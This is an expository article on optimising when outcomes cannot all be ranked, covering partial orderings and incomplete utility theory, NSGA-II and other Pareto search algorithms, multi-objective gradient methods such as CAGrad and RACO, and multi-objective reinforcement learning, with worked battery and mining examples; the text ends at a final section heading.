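# Optimisation when some outcomes cannot be ranked: Pareto search, multi-objective agents and incomplete preferences

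## What does it mean to optimise when some outcomes cannot be ranked?

Optimisation means steering a system towards outcomes that are high in some ranking. Engineers do it when they adjust a design until no further change improves it, and evolution does it without a designer. Economists usually write the ranking as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and machine-learning researchers use rewards and losses in much the same way. Any two numbers can be ordered, so anyone who describes a goal by a single number assumes that, of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other.

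Many rankings people use lack this property. For example, one battery may hold more charge while another lasts more years, and a buyer may have no rate at which to trade charge for years. Optimisers can work with such gaps. Some search algorithms return a set of trade-offs instead of one winner, some learning systems pursue several rewards at once, and some theorists propose artificial agents designed to lack preferences between certain options. In each case, the ranking rules out some options but leaves several, and something other than the ranking must determine which of these the optimiser takes.

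### Moving up an ordering

The most general model of optimisation uses orderings instead of numbers. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, builds it from one ordering over the states of a system and another over moments in time. A system optimises if its later states rank higher than its earlier ones. The system doesn't need to have goals, so a ball rolling downhill qualifies if lower positions rank higher in the ordering. According to the page, a key property of an ordering is that one can tell which of any two different elements is greater. The model still works without that property, but a system can then also move between states that cannot be ranked against each other.

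A manufacturer scores battery designs on capacity and lifespan. Design A scores 8 on capacity and 3 on lifespan, design B scores 4 and 7, and design C scores 3 and 3. A *Pareto-dominates* C, which means that A is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B also dominates C. But A scores higher than B on capacity and lower on lifespan, so if the manufacturer ranks designs by Pareto dominance alone, A and B are *incomparable*, which means that neither ranks at least as good as the other.

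Such a ranking is a *partial ordering*. It is transitive, which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. It may leave some pairs unranked. It may also contain ties, so mathematicians prefer to call it a preorder. A *complete ordering* ranks every pair.

An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option beats it. Among A, B and C, no design is best, but A and B are both maximal. The maximal options are also the best ones when the ordering is complete, but a partial ordering can have many maximal options and no best one. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates, which here are A and B.

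A slightly better version of A, called A+, scores (9, 3). It dominates A but not B. A *completion* is a complete ordering that keeps every ranking of the partial one and fills its gaps. The four designs have five completions, because B must stay above C but can rank below A, level with A, between A and A+, level with A+, or above A+. *Scalarisation*, which turns several objectives into one number, amounts to choosing a completion. Summing the scores puts B level with A at 11. If lifespan counts double, B ranks first with 18, against 15 for A+.

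When some outcomes cannot be ranked, a process can move up from C to A, down from A to C, or sideways between the incomparable designs A and B. A series of sideways steps can leave the process worse off than when it started. Suppose it goes from (8, 3) to (4, 7) and then to (7, 3). Each step joins two incomparable designs, but the process ends below its starting point, with less capacity and the same lifespan. Whether an optimiser ever takes such a path depends on its rule for choosing between incomparable options, which the ordering does not provide.

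### Incomparable is not the same as tied

A and B are incomparable rather than tied, as a small improvement to A shows. If they were tied, anything better than A would also be better than B, by transitivity, so A+ would beat B. It does not, because A+ still has the shorter life. Incomparability, unlike a tie, can survive a small improvement to one option. It does not survive every improvement, since a design that scored (8, 7) would dominate B.

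The same test rules out representing these preferences with a single utility number. A+ is better than A, so it must have a higher number. B is neither better nor worse than A, so it must have the same number as A. B is also neither better nor worse than A+, so it must have the same number as A+. But then A and A+ have equal numbers, which contradicts A+ having the higher one. Philosophers and economists say that an agent with these preferences has a *preferential gap* between A and B, and that its preferences are *incomplete*.

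A gap in a ranking can follow from a definite interest, and not only from a failure to do the sums, as the batteries might suggest. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (Hack, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Ulm, gives the example of a casino owner comparing games in which gamblers bet on the result of a random draw. Gamblers may bet on one result or several, but never on all of them. The owner counts one game as at least as good as another only if it gives the gambler no higher a best chance of winning, however many results the gambler bets on.

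In an invented example, one game has three results with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a second has three with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. If players bet on one result, the second game is safer for the house, because their best chance of winning is 0.5 rather than 0.6. If they bet on two, the first is safer, because their best chance is 0.8 rather than 0.95. The owner therefore ranks neither game above the other, although Shannon entropy, the usual one-number measure of uncertainty, is higher for the first (about 1.37 bits against 1.23). Hack concludes that neither entropy nor any other single function can represent the owner's preferences faithfully.

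A single function can still find a maximal option. If it assigns higher values to options the ordering ranks strictly higher, any option that maximises it is maximal. *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022), reprinted in Hack's thesis, studies which orderings admit such "optimization principles". But maximising the function may miss other maximal options. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) gives a set of probability distributions on which maximising entropy misses some of the maximal ones. Likewise, the doubled weight on lifespan always selects battery B and never A, although no rival beats A either.

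### Where the utility theorem needs completeness

So far the outcomes have been certain. When they are uncertain, even a complete ranking may not determine which action is better. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines five states ordered from worst to best. One action gives a 30% chance of the second-worst state and a 70% chance of the second-best. The other gives a 40% chance of the worst and a 60% chance of the best. To tell which action is better, we need to know how much better each state is than the next, as well as their order.

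The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s provides such numbers. It concerns *lotteries*, probability distributions over outcomes, and it starts from four conditions on an agent's ranking of them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
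- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

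Completeness is needed to give each outcome a single utility. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we offer the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The agent takes the certain outcome when p is close to 0 and the lottery when p is close to 1. If it can rank the two at every p, continuity gives a value of p at which it is indifferent, and that value is the outcome's utility. Without completeness, there may be a range of p, say from 0.4 to 0.7, where the agent has no ranking, and nothing in its preferences singles out one value in that range as the utility.

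In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He noted that people also violate the other axioms, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. In his example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are 25% coffee and 75% tea. The person is unwilling to name the odds at which the two options would be equally good. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such a case. He asked the same about choices so hypothetical that the person will never face them and choices too complicated for intuition.

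He then showed that a utility function still exists. If the agent prefers x to y, then x has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Many different functions can represent the same preferences in this way. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as false in its original form and gave extra conditions under which it holds.

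*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) represents an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as much expected utility as y. The paper proves that such a set exists, and is essentially unique, whenever the other standard axioms hold and the space of prizes meets a technical condition. The battery case has the same form, with capacity and lifespan as the two functions. One design ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both. An agent can therefore give up completeness and keep the rest of the theory, but it no longer has a single number that determines what it should choose.

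### Why a ranking may have gaps

Some outcomes cannot be ranked because they involve values that do not reduce to one another. Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues this in a paper whose title ends "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". He says using a single objective function causes practical and conceptual problems when several independent objectives matter. He points to impossibility theorems in ethics, which appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can be consistent with all of people's strong moral intuitions.

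*Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) describes how such a conflict affects one person who finds several utility functions reasonable. Where the functions disagree, the person reaches no overall judgement. The person therefore has no exact exchange rate between two goods, and gives up a unit of one only for a large amount of the other. A manufacturer with such preferences that already builds A might refuse to switch to B, and would also have refused to switch to A if it had started with B.

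Other gaps come from not knowing enough. Mandler notes that the same indecision arises when agents cannot settle on one set of probabilities. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, where a person has several probability distributions, from indecisiveness in tastes, where a person has several utility functions. More evidence can narrow the range of probabilities and so may close a gap in beliefs, but it does not settle a question of taste, such as how many years of battery life an hour of charge is worth.

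A ranking may also not cover the choice being made. In *Partial preferences and models*, Stuart Armstrong considers someone deciding whether to walk or run home. The person forms a preference assuming that many background facts, such as Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 probe, stay in their normal range. If Voyager 2 is about to land on the person's head, the preference no longer applies. Armstrong later replaced his formal model with the more general preorder, which expressed everything he wanted but seemed to him less like the way people think.

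Finally, an optimiser may act on behalf of several people or bodies, called its principals. Suppose the battery maker has two owners, one who cares only about capacity and one who cares only about lifespan, and the firm acts only on judgements they share. Each owner has a complete ordering, but the firm doesn't, and neither owner could give it one by thinking harder about their own preferences.

### What happens to bits of optimisation

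One would like to say how strongly a process optimises as well as whether it does. *Order-theoretic optimization* concedes that an ordering alone is too little for this and that one typically needs more structure, such as a probability measure. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the states that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, divide by the number of all states, and take the base-2 logarithm of the inverse:

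bits = log₂ (all states ÷ states at least as good as the one reached)

A process that reaches the second-best of eight states scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. Where counting states makes no sense, the measure replaces the share of states that are at least as good with the probability that the outcome would have been at least as good without an optimiser.

Critics also object to the measure for reasons unrelated to gaps in the ordering. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the agent's ideal world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though it is no harder to press. Yudkowsky expected that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offered the measure as a standard to reason with.

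For a partial ordering, an earlier problem arises with the phrase "states at least as good". Much depends on how it is interpreted, as an example shows. Suppose the manufacturer can build any battery whose two scores, i and j, are positive whole numbers with a sum of at most 11, which gives 55 possible designs. The ten designs whose scores sum to exactly 11, including A and B, are maximal.

Adding objectives makes it harder to narrow the choice. With two scores, 10 of the 55 designs are maximal, and with a third score under the same cap, 45 of 165 are. O'Mahony and Wilson, in *Sorted-Pareto Dominance and Qualitative Notions of Optimality*, warn that Pareto dominance can leave an unmanageably large number of optimal decisions. They propose comparing options after sorting each one's scores by size, which makes sense only if a 7 for capacity means as much as a 7 for lifespan. In the two-score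 example, this would tie mirror images such as (10, 1) and (1, 10) but still leave all ten designs maximal.

To measure optimisation in bits, one can count only the designs that are at least as good as the one reached, or count every design that is not worse, which also includes the incomparable ones.

| Design reached | At least as good | Bits | Not worse | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 1 | 5.8 | 46 | 0.26 |
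| (5, 6) | 1 | 5.8 | 26 | 1.08 |
| (5, 5) | 3 | 4.2 | 31 | 0.83 |

The first count gives every maximal design the top score, log₂(55), because no other design is at least as good. That looks too high, because a process that reliably reaches the front but picks a design on it at random has only narrowed 55 designs to ten, which is about 2.5 bits.

The second count also gives an odd result. The design (5, 5) is not maximal, since (5, 6) beats it, yet it scores three times as much as (10, 1), which nothing beats. This happens because middling designs dominate more designs than extreme ones do. The design (10, 1) is better than only nine designs and is incomparable with the other 45.

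The two counts are the ends of a range. The first gives a design's value in bits under the completion most favourable to it, where everything incomparable ranks below it, and the second gives its value under the least favourable, where everything incomparable ranks above it. Any other completion gives a value in between. If the manufacturer ranks designs by the sum of their two scores, all ten maximal designs tie at 2.5 bits. If capacity counts double, (10, 1) gets the full 5.8 bits and (5, 6) gets 2.2. The partial ordering alone only places the value for (10, 1) between 0.26 and 5.8 bits.

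A low score on the second count is therefore poor evidence of a mild optimiser. The design (10, 1) sacrifices nearly all lifespan for capacity, which is about as extreme a trade-off as this set of designs allows, yet it ties with (1, 10) for the lowest score of the ten maximal designs.

No published version of the measure for partial orderings seems to exist. The work on optimization principles is about whether a suitable function exists for a given ordering, not how strong the optimisation is. The closest is a formula for outcomes with two components, which a commenter posted under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. It compares the chance of doing at least as well on the pair with the chances of doing at least as well on each component separately. If "at least as well on the pair" means at least as well on both components, the formula includes the first count above. But the formula measures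 how much the two components depend on each other, and the commenter did not discuss pairs that cannot be ranked.

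## How does Pareto search select among unranked candidates?

A Pareto search algorithm looks for a set of designs that covers the Pareto front, and a person usually picks one of them afterwards. Evolutionary algorithms suit the task because they work on a population of candidates, so one run can produce many trade-offs. The population usually has a fixed size, so when there are more non-dominated candidates than places, the algorithm must discard some of them, and Pareto dominance does not determine which ones.

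The best-known algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. In *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) designed it to spread candidates along the front without the user having to specify how far apart they should be.

### One generation of NSGA-II

Each generation starts with N parents and N offspring.

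1. Merge the parents and offspring into one pool.
2. Sort the pool into layers. Layer 1 contains the candidates that no other candidate in the pool dominates. With those set aside, layer 2 contains the candidates that nothing remaining dominates, and so on.
3. Fill the N places in the next population layer by layer, until a layer no longer fits.
4. From that layer, keep the candidates with the largest *crowding distance*, which estimates how much empty space surrounds a candidate.
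5. Draw survivors in pairs and let the better of each pair breed. A candidate is better if it is in an earlier layer or, within one layer, if it has the larger crowding distance. Recombining and mutating the winners gives N new offspring.

To find a candidate's crowding distance, the algorithm sorts its layer by one objective, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the layer's range on that objective. It repeats this for each objective and adds the results. The candidates at either end of an objective get an infinite distance, so the algorithm favours them.

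Suppose the battery manufacturer runs NSGA-II with a population of three. The parents score (9, 1), (6, 5) and (3, 2) on capacity and lifespan, and the offspring score (7, 4), (2, 8) and (5, 3).

| Design | Layer | Crowding distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 1 | infinite | kept |
| (2, 8) | 1 | infinite | kept |
| (6, 5) | 1 | 5/7 + 4/7 = 1.29 | kept |
| (7, 4) | 1 | 3/7 + 4/7 = 1.00 | discarded |
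| (5, 3) | 2 | not needed | discarded |
| (3, 2) | 3 | not needed | discarded |

The algorithm discards (7, 4) although nothing in the pool dominates it. It also prefers (9, 1) to (5, 3), although the two are incomparable. The design (5, 3) is in layer 2 only because (7, 4) and (6, 5) dominate it, but the sorting ranks it below everything in layer 1. So the layers already add rankings that Pareto dominance does not contain.

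Deb and colleagues introduce their comparison rule as a partial order, but within a given pool it ranks or ties every pair of candidates. Still, the rule does not complete the ordering over designs, because crowding distance depends on which other candidates are present. If the pool contained (5, 6) instead of (2, 8), the crowding distances would be 1.55 for (7, 4) and 0.90 for (6, 5), so the algorithm would keep (7, 4) and discard (6, 5). No fixed utility function over designs could produce both this choice and the one made from the original pool.

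The rule works well with two objectives. Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with PAES and SPEA on nine test problems, allowing each algorithm 25,000 evaluations. NSGA-II found the most even spread on all nine and came closest to the true front on seven.

### Why dominance selects weakly when objectives are many

If the objectives are independent and ties don't occur, a random candidate beats another on all m objectives with probability 1/2ᵐ. Either candidate can dominate the other, so the chance that dominance ranks a random pair is 2/2ᵐ. This is 1 in 2 for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten.

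The number of non-dominated candidates follows from a short argument. Sort n random points from best to worst on the last objective. Only the points above the k-th can dominate it, and they already beat it on that objective. The k-th point is therefore non-dominated exactly when none of the top k dominates it on the other m − 1 objectives. Any of the k points is equally likely to pass this test, so the chance is the expected number that pass, Eₘ₋₁(k), divided by k. Adding up the chances gives

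Eₘ(n) = Eₘ₋₁(1)/1 + Eₘ₋₁(2)/2 + … + Eₘ₋₁(n)/n, with E₁ = 1.

For two objectives, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The table gives the results for 1,000 points. Its last column shows, in bits of optimisation, how far an optimiser narrows the set of candidates by picking a non-dominated point at random.

| Objectives | Chance that dominance ranks a pair | Expected non-dominated points | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
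| 2 | 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 28.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 157.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 765.2 | 0.4 |

Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, give the same figure for ten objectives, using an equivalent formula. They also warn against using the usual approximation, (log n)ᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!, for moderate numbers of objectives. For 1,000 points and ten objectives, the approximation gives only about 99.

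Real objectives often conflict, and then even fewer candidates drop out. The same paper considers points drawn at random from a region where the scores are all positive and sum to at most 1, so a high score on one objective limits the others. With six objectives, about 863 of 1,000 points are non-dominated, compared with about 270 from the formula above for independent scores. When objectives rise and fall together, more candidates drop out than when scores are independent. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), which measures these shares on artificial test problems, notes that a small change in the chance of ranking one pair can noticeably change the chance that a whole population contains no ranked pair.

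Experiments with evolutionary algorithms show the same loss of selection. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, describe two early ones. When Khare, Yao and Deb raised the number of objectives from two to eight, NSGA-II had increasing trouble converging on the front. The two other algorithms they tried also had various problems. Purshouse and Fleming found that the non-dominated share of the population quickly rose to 100% and few new candidates dominated existing ones. Fewer settings of the algorithm gave good results as they added objectives.

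These experiments don't establish whether the shortage of ranked pairs causes the poor performance. *Effects of Discretization of Decision and Objective Spaces on the Performance* (2020) tests this more directly by rounding the scores. In its example, where lower scores are better, two candidates score (450, 523, 651, 733, 869) and (453, 510, 621, 703, 870). Neither dominates the other, because the second is much better on three objectives but slightly worse on two. After rounding to two significant figures, the small losses disappear and the second candidate dominates. Rounding improved NSGA-II's results on 21 of 30 problems with many objectives. It works by allowing more pairs to be ranked, since it ignores small enough losses. It also discards some real differences, so a candidate that is slightly better on every objective may tie with its rival.

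### Where crowding distance fails

When almost every candidate is in layer 1, NSGA-II's choices depend almost entirely on crowding distance. Zheng and Doerr proved that this leads to failure on a very simple problem, in which each candidate is a string of n zeros and ones. In the two-objective version, one score counts the zeros and the other counts the ones. Every string is therefore maximal, and the algorithm only has to find one string for each possible pair of scores. A population four times the size of the front is enough to do this efficiently.

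With four objectives, the string is divided into two halves, and the zeros and ones in each half are scored separately. For a string of 400 bits, the front grows from 401 points to 40,401. NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of this front for a time exponential in the front's size, even if the population is several times larger than the front. The paper also gives a three-objective example with the same result.

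Crowding distance finds a candidate's neighbours separately for each objective. With two objectives, sorting a layer by one score also sorts it by the other in reverse, so a candidate has the same neighbours both times. A candidate can have different neighbours in each sort when there are three objectives.

Zheng and Doerr give an example with five candidates and four objectives. The first two candidates both score 0 on the third objective and 200 on the fourth. On the first two objectives, one of them scores 99 and 101, and the other scores 101 and 99. The next two candidates follow the same pattern with the two pairs of objectives exchanged, and the fifth scores 100 on everything. The first two are nearly identical, as are the next two. The fifth is far from all the others, so an algorithm meant to preserve a good spread should keep it. But on each objective, its score of 100 lies between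 a 99 and a 101, which belong to candidates that are far away on other objectives. Its crowding distance is therefore only 8/101, or about 0.08, while every other candidate's is at least 1.98. If the algorithm has to discard one of the five, it discards the fifth.

*Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) proves a similar failure on a second test problem with four or more objectives. With n bits and m objectives, at most 4n + 2m candidates can have a crowding distance above zero. For 400 bits and four objectives, that is 1,608 candidates, while the front again has 40,401 points. All other candidates tie at zero, and the algorithm chooses among them at random, so it loses parts of the front.

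An algorithm can avoid choosing among unranked candidates by keeping them all. SEMO, a simpler algorithm that theorists study, removes a candidate only when it finds another at least as good on every objective. It needs no tie-break, but its population can grow as large as the Pareto front.

### Other rules, other survivors

A less drastic repair is to change the tie-break. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) proposes a new formula for crowding distance. NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II, replaces crowding distance with reference points. Zheng and Doerr cite a proof that NSGA-III does not have the difficulties they found in NSGA-II. Both repairs still choose between individual candidates.

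Another approach ranks whole sets. The *hypervolume* of a set is the size of the region its members dominate, measured from a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. For two objectives, it is an area. The four layer-1 batteries cover an area of 42 measured from (0, 0). Removing (9, 1) reduces the area by 2, (7, 4) by 3, (6, 5) by 4 and (2, 8) by 6. An algorithm that keeps the set of three with the largest hypervolume therefore drops (9, 1), which NSGA-II was certain to keep.

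Hypervolume gives every set a number, so it ranks any two sets, but the ranking depends on the reference point. If the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), removing (9, 1) reduces the hypervolume by 4 and removing (7, 4) still reduces it by 3, so the algorithm drops (7, 4) instead. For a set with one member, hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is the product of the scores. With a population of one, the algorithm would therefore use a complete ranking of designs, with (6, 5) first at 30 and (9, 1) last at 9.

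Decomposition divides the search into several searches, each with a single combined objective. In MOEA/D, the best-known algorithm of this type, each search combines the original objectives differently, for example with different weights, and solutions found in one search are used in others. Each set of positive weights gives a completion of the Pareto ordering. Among the four batteries, (9, 1) wins if capacity counts double, (2, 8) wins if lifespan counts double, and (7, 4) and (6, 5) tie for first if the weights are equal. The algorithm keeps a variety of designs because it follows many complete rankings at once, and the list of weights determines which parts of the front it covers.

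A Pareto search returns a set of options, and someone still has to choose one. *Preference Optimization on Pareto Sets*, by Roy, So and Ma, treats this choice as a second optimisation, which minimises a separate preference function over the Pareto-optimal options. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard even in the linear case, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Their method looks for approximate solutions.

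### Gradient methods take one step at a time

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which changes one set of parameters a little at a time to reduce a loss. When there are several losses, each has its own gradient, which points in the direction that increases that loss fastest. A small step reduces every loss if it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with each gradient.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a small step that improves every loss at once. It finds the shortest weighted average of the losses' gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and moves in the opposite direction. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every loss at once, and the algorithm stops at a *Pareto-critical* point. Every Pareto-optimal point in the interior of the search space is Pareto-critical, but a Pareto-critical point need not be optimal,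 because the test only covers small steps.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) may stop at an unwanted trade-off. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) instead starts from the gradient of the average loss. It considers steps near the one that gradient would give, with a constant c limiting how far they can differ from it. It then picks the step whose smallest improvement across the individual losses is largest.

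Suppose two losses have gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The table shows roughly how much each loss changes per unit of learning rate under three rules.

| Rule | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | −7.0 | +0.5 |
| MGDA | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | −5.1 | −0.8 |

The plain average makes the second loss worse. MGDA improves both losses but loses most of the progress on the first. CAGrad also improves both here and keeps most of that progress.

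Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt CAGrad to language model training. Their method, RACO, uses pairs of responses in which one is better on a particular objective. For each objective, a loss trains the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The user sets a weight for each objective, and the weighted gradient replaces the plain average gradient used in CAGrad.

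RACO also limits CAGrad's correction, which can otherwise shift the model too far towards an objective that the user considers minor. It caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. For example, if the user chose weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, the cap reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. RACO then rescales the correction to its usual length, keeping the weights in a ratio of 3 to 2.

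Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, any point to which RACO converges is Pareto-critical and also a critical point of the weighted loss. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss would stop there too. The user's weights, which amount to a completion, therefore restrict where training can end. The conflict-averse correction changes the path, which can affect which critical point training reaches, because a neural network's weighted loss may have many.

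The experiments compare RACO with DPO Loss Weight and AMoPO, which combine the losses by weighting them. In one experiment, models learned to summarise Reddit posts. People judged which of two summaries was of higher quality, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The higher-quality summary was the longer one in 60% of the 92,858 examples. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, with five settings of the weights. RACO achieved the best set of trade-offs on both models. When quality had a weight of 0.8 on the Llama model, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Runs without the cap did worse, mainly at the most unequal weights.

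The second task set helpfulness against harmlessness, on prompts that include requests for dangerous information. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs for RACO across four Qwen and Gemma models, but the head-to-head results were less consistent. A language model, GPT-5.1, compared RACO's responses with each rival's at three settings of the weights. RACO won between 43% and 79% of the time, and less than half the time in six of the 24 comparisons, all with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 or 0.5. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first. At those weights RACO tends to give up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness, and a judge given different priorities might have preferred its responses.

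## Are multi-objective reinforcement learners utility maximisers in disguise?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward over time. In the standard version, the agent receives one number after each action and learns to maximise the expected total, so its ordering of ways to behave is complete. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the number with a list of numbers, one per objective. Some ways of behaving then can't be ranked against each other, just as batteries A and B couldn't. But under fairly common conditions, a maximiser of a single weighted sum of the objectives could also have made any undominated choice this learner makes.

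### Rewards as vectors

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* determines which action the agent takes in each situation. In a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define it, only the reward changes, from a number to a vector. The value of a policy is then also a vector:

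V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Pareto dominance compares these vectors, so the Pareto front is now a set of policies.

Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. Suppose the minerals are copper and tin, and the returns in tonnes are (1, 0) at the copper site, (0, 1) at the tin site and (0.4, 0.4) at the mixed site. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front.

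### Who picks the policy, and when

If the company knows the price of each metal in advance, it can use the prices as weights in training, and the learner returns one policy. If prices change daily, the learner can prepare a set of policies beforehand, and the company picks the best one at the current prices. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that weighs delays against pollution credits. The price of credits fluctuates, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible.

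Sometimes nobody can state the weights. A new train line might speed up journeys but block a beautiful view, and the planners may be unable to put a figure on the loss. In such cases the algorithm keeps only the policies that would be optimal under some set of weights, and a person or committee chooses among them.

One neural network can represent the whole set of policies. Terekhov and Gulcehre do this in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by giving the network the weights on the objectives as an extra input. During training, they draw these weights at random, run the policy with them and adjust it to increase the corresponding weighted sum. They tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which bigger treasures take more fuel to reach. Their methods covered the true Pareto front well, though some produced a few outliers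 where the weight on fuel was close to zero. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

In all these cases the choice comes from weights or from a person. Roijers and colleagues assume that a person who picks a policy is applying a scalarisation function, perhaps only implicitly. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) takes the same approach and argues that the agent should always aim to maximise the user's utility. This assumes that the user already has a complete ranking of the outcomes. A committee torn between a view and a faster train may not have one, and a single choice from the Pareto front would not prove that it does.

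### Why every point on the front maximises a weighted sum

Suppose the company may choose its site at random. If it goes to the copper site with probability p and to the tin site otherwise, its expected return is (p, 1 − p), which lies on the straight line between the returns from the two sites. Any two policies can be mixed in this way, so the set of achievable expected returns is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

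1. Take any point v on the Pareto front. The points that are better than v on every objective form a convex region of their own, and none of them is achievable.
2. A straight line can separate two convex regions that do not overlap (with more than two objectives, a plane or its equivalent). This line passes through v, because both regions reach up to v.
3. Along a straight line, some weighted sum of the objectives is constant. Choose its sign so that the sum is higher on the side with the better points. No achievable point then has a higher sum than v.
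4. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, a large enough gain on that objective would push the sum below its value at v, although the point would still be better than v on every objective.

So v maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is on the front. This may not hold if a weight is zero. If only copper counts, a policy that yields (1, 0) ties with one that yields (1, 0.3), even though the second dominates the first.

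Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove a sharper version for problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. In these problems, the achievable returns form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and strictly positive weights are enough to find every Pareto-optimal policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the same geometry for discounted rewards. It also relies on an earlier theorem that any return achievable by some policy is achievable by one that depends only on the current state.

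In the mining example, let copper have weight w and tin 1 − w. The copper site scores w, the tin site scores 1 − w and the mixed site always scores 0.4. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, no weighting selects the mixed site, even though none of the three sites dominates another. This apparent flaw in weighted sums disappears once the company can mix policies. A fair coin toss between copper and tin has an expected return of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the mixed site on both metals, so the mixed site is no longer on the front.

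Weights can still leave the choice unsettled. With equal weights, the copper site, the tin site and every mixture of the two score 0.5. With any other weights, one of the two sites scores highest, so no weighting makes the fair coin toss the only best option. Qiu and colleagues consider this a practical weakness and recommend *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective. Here the best value is one tonne for either metal, so the mixture (p, 1 − p) falls short by 1 − p on copper and by p on tin. With equal weights, the rule selects p = 0.5. If copper shortfalls count three times as much, it selects p = 0.75. Different weights therefore select different points along the edge.

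### When the agent cannot mix

The convexity argument fails if the agent has to use a deterministic policy. Roijers and colleagues point out that it may be inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by coin toss. If the agent can't randomise between policies, the mixed site stays on the front, but no weighted sum selects it. The Tchebycheff rule with equal weights selects it because its largest shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for the other sites. Another approach is to give the network a target return instead of weights. Terekhov and Gulcehre note that Pareto Conditioned Networks do this and so can cover fronts that curve inwards, although the method is not suited to environments with random outcomes.

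An agent can sometimes alternate between actions instead of randomising. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White (1982), an agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always taking (1, 1) is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating dominates whenever γ is above 0.5. The agent must remember which reward it took last, but it needs no randomness. The restriction to deterministic policies therefore matters most for decisions that an agent makes only once.

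### Utility of the average or average of the utility

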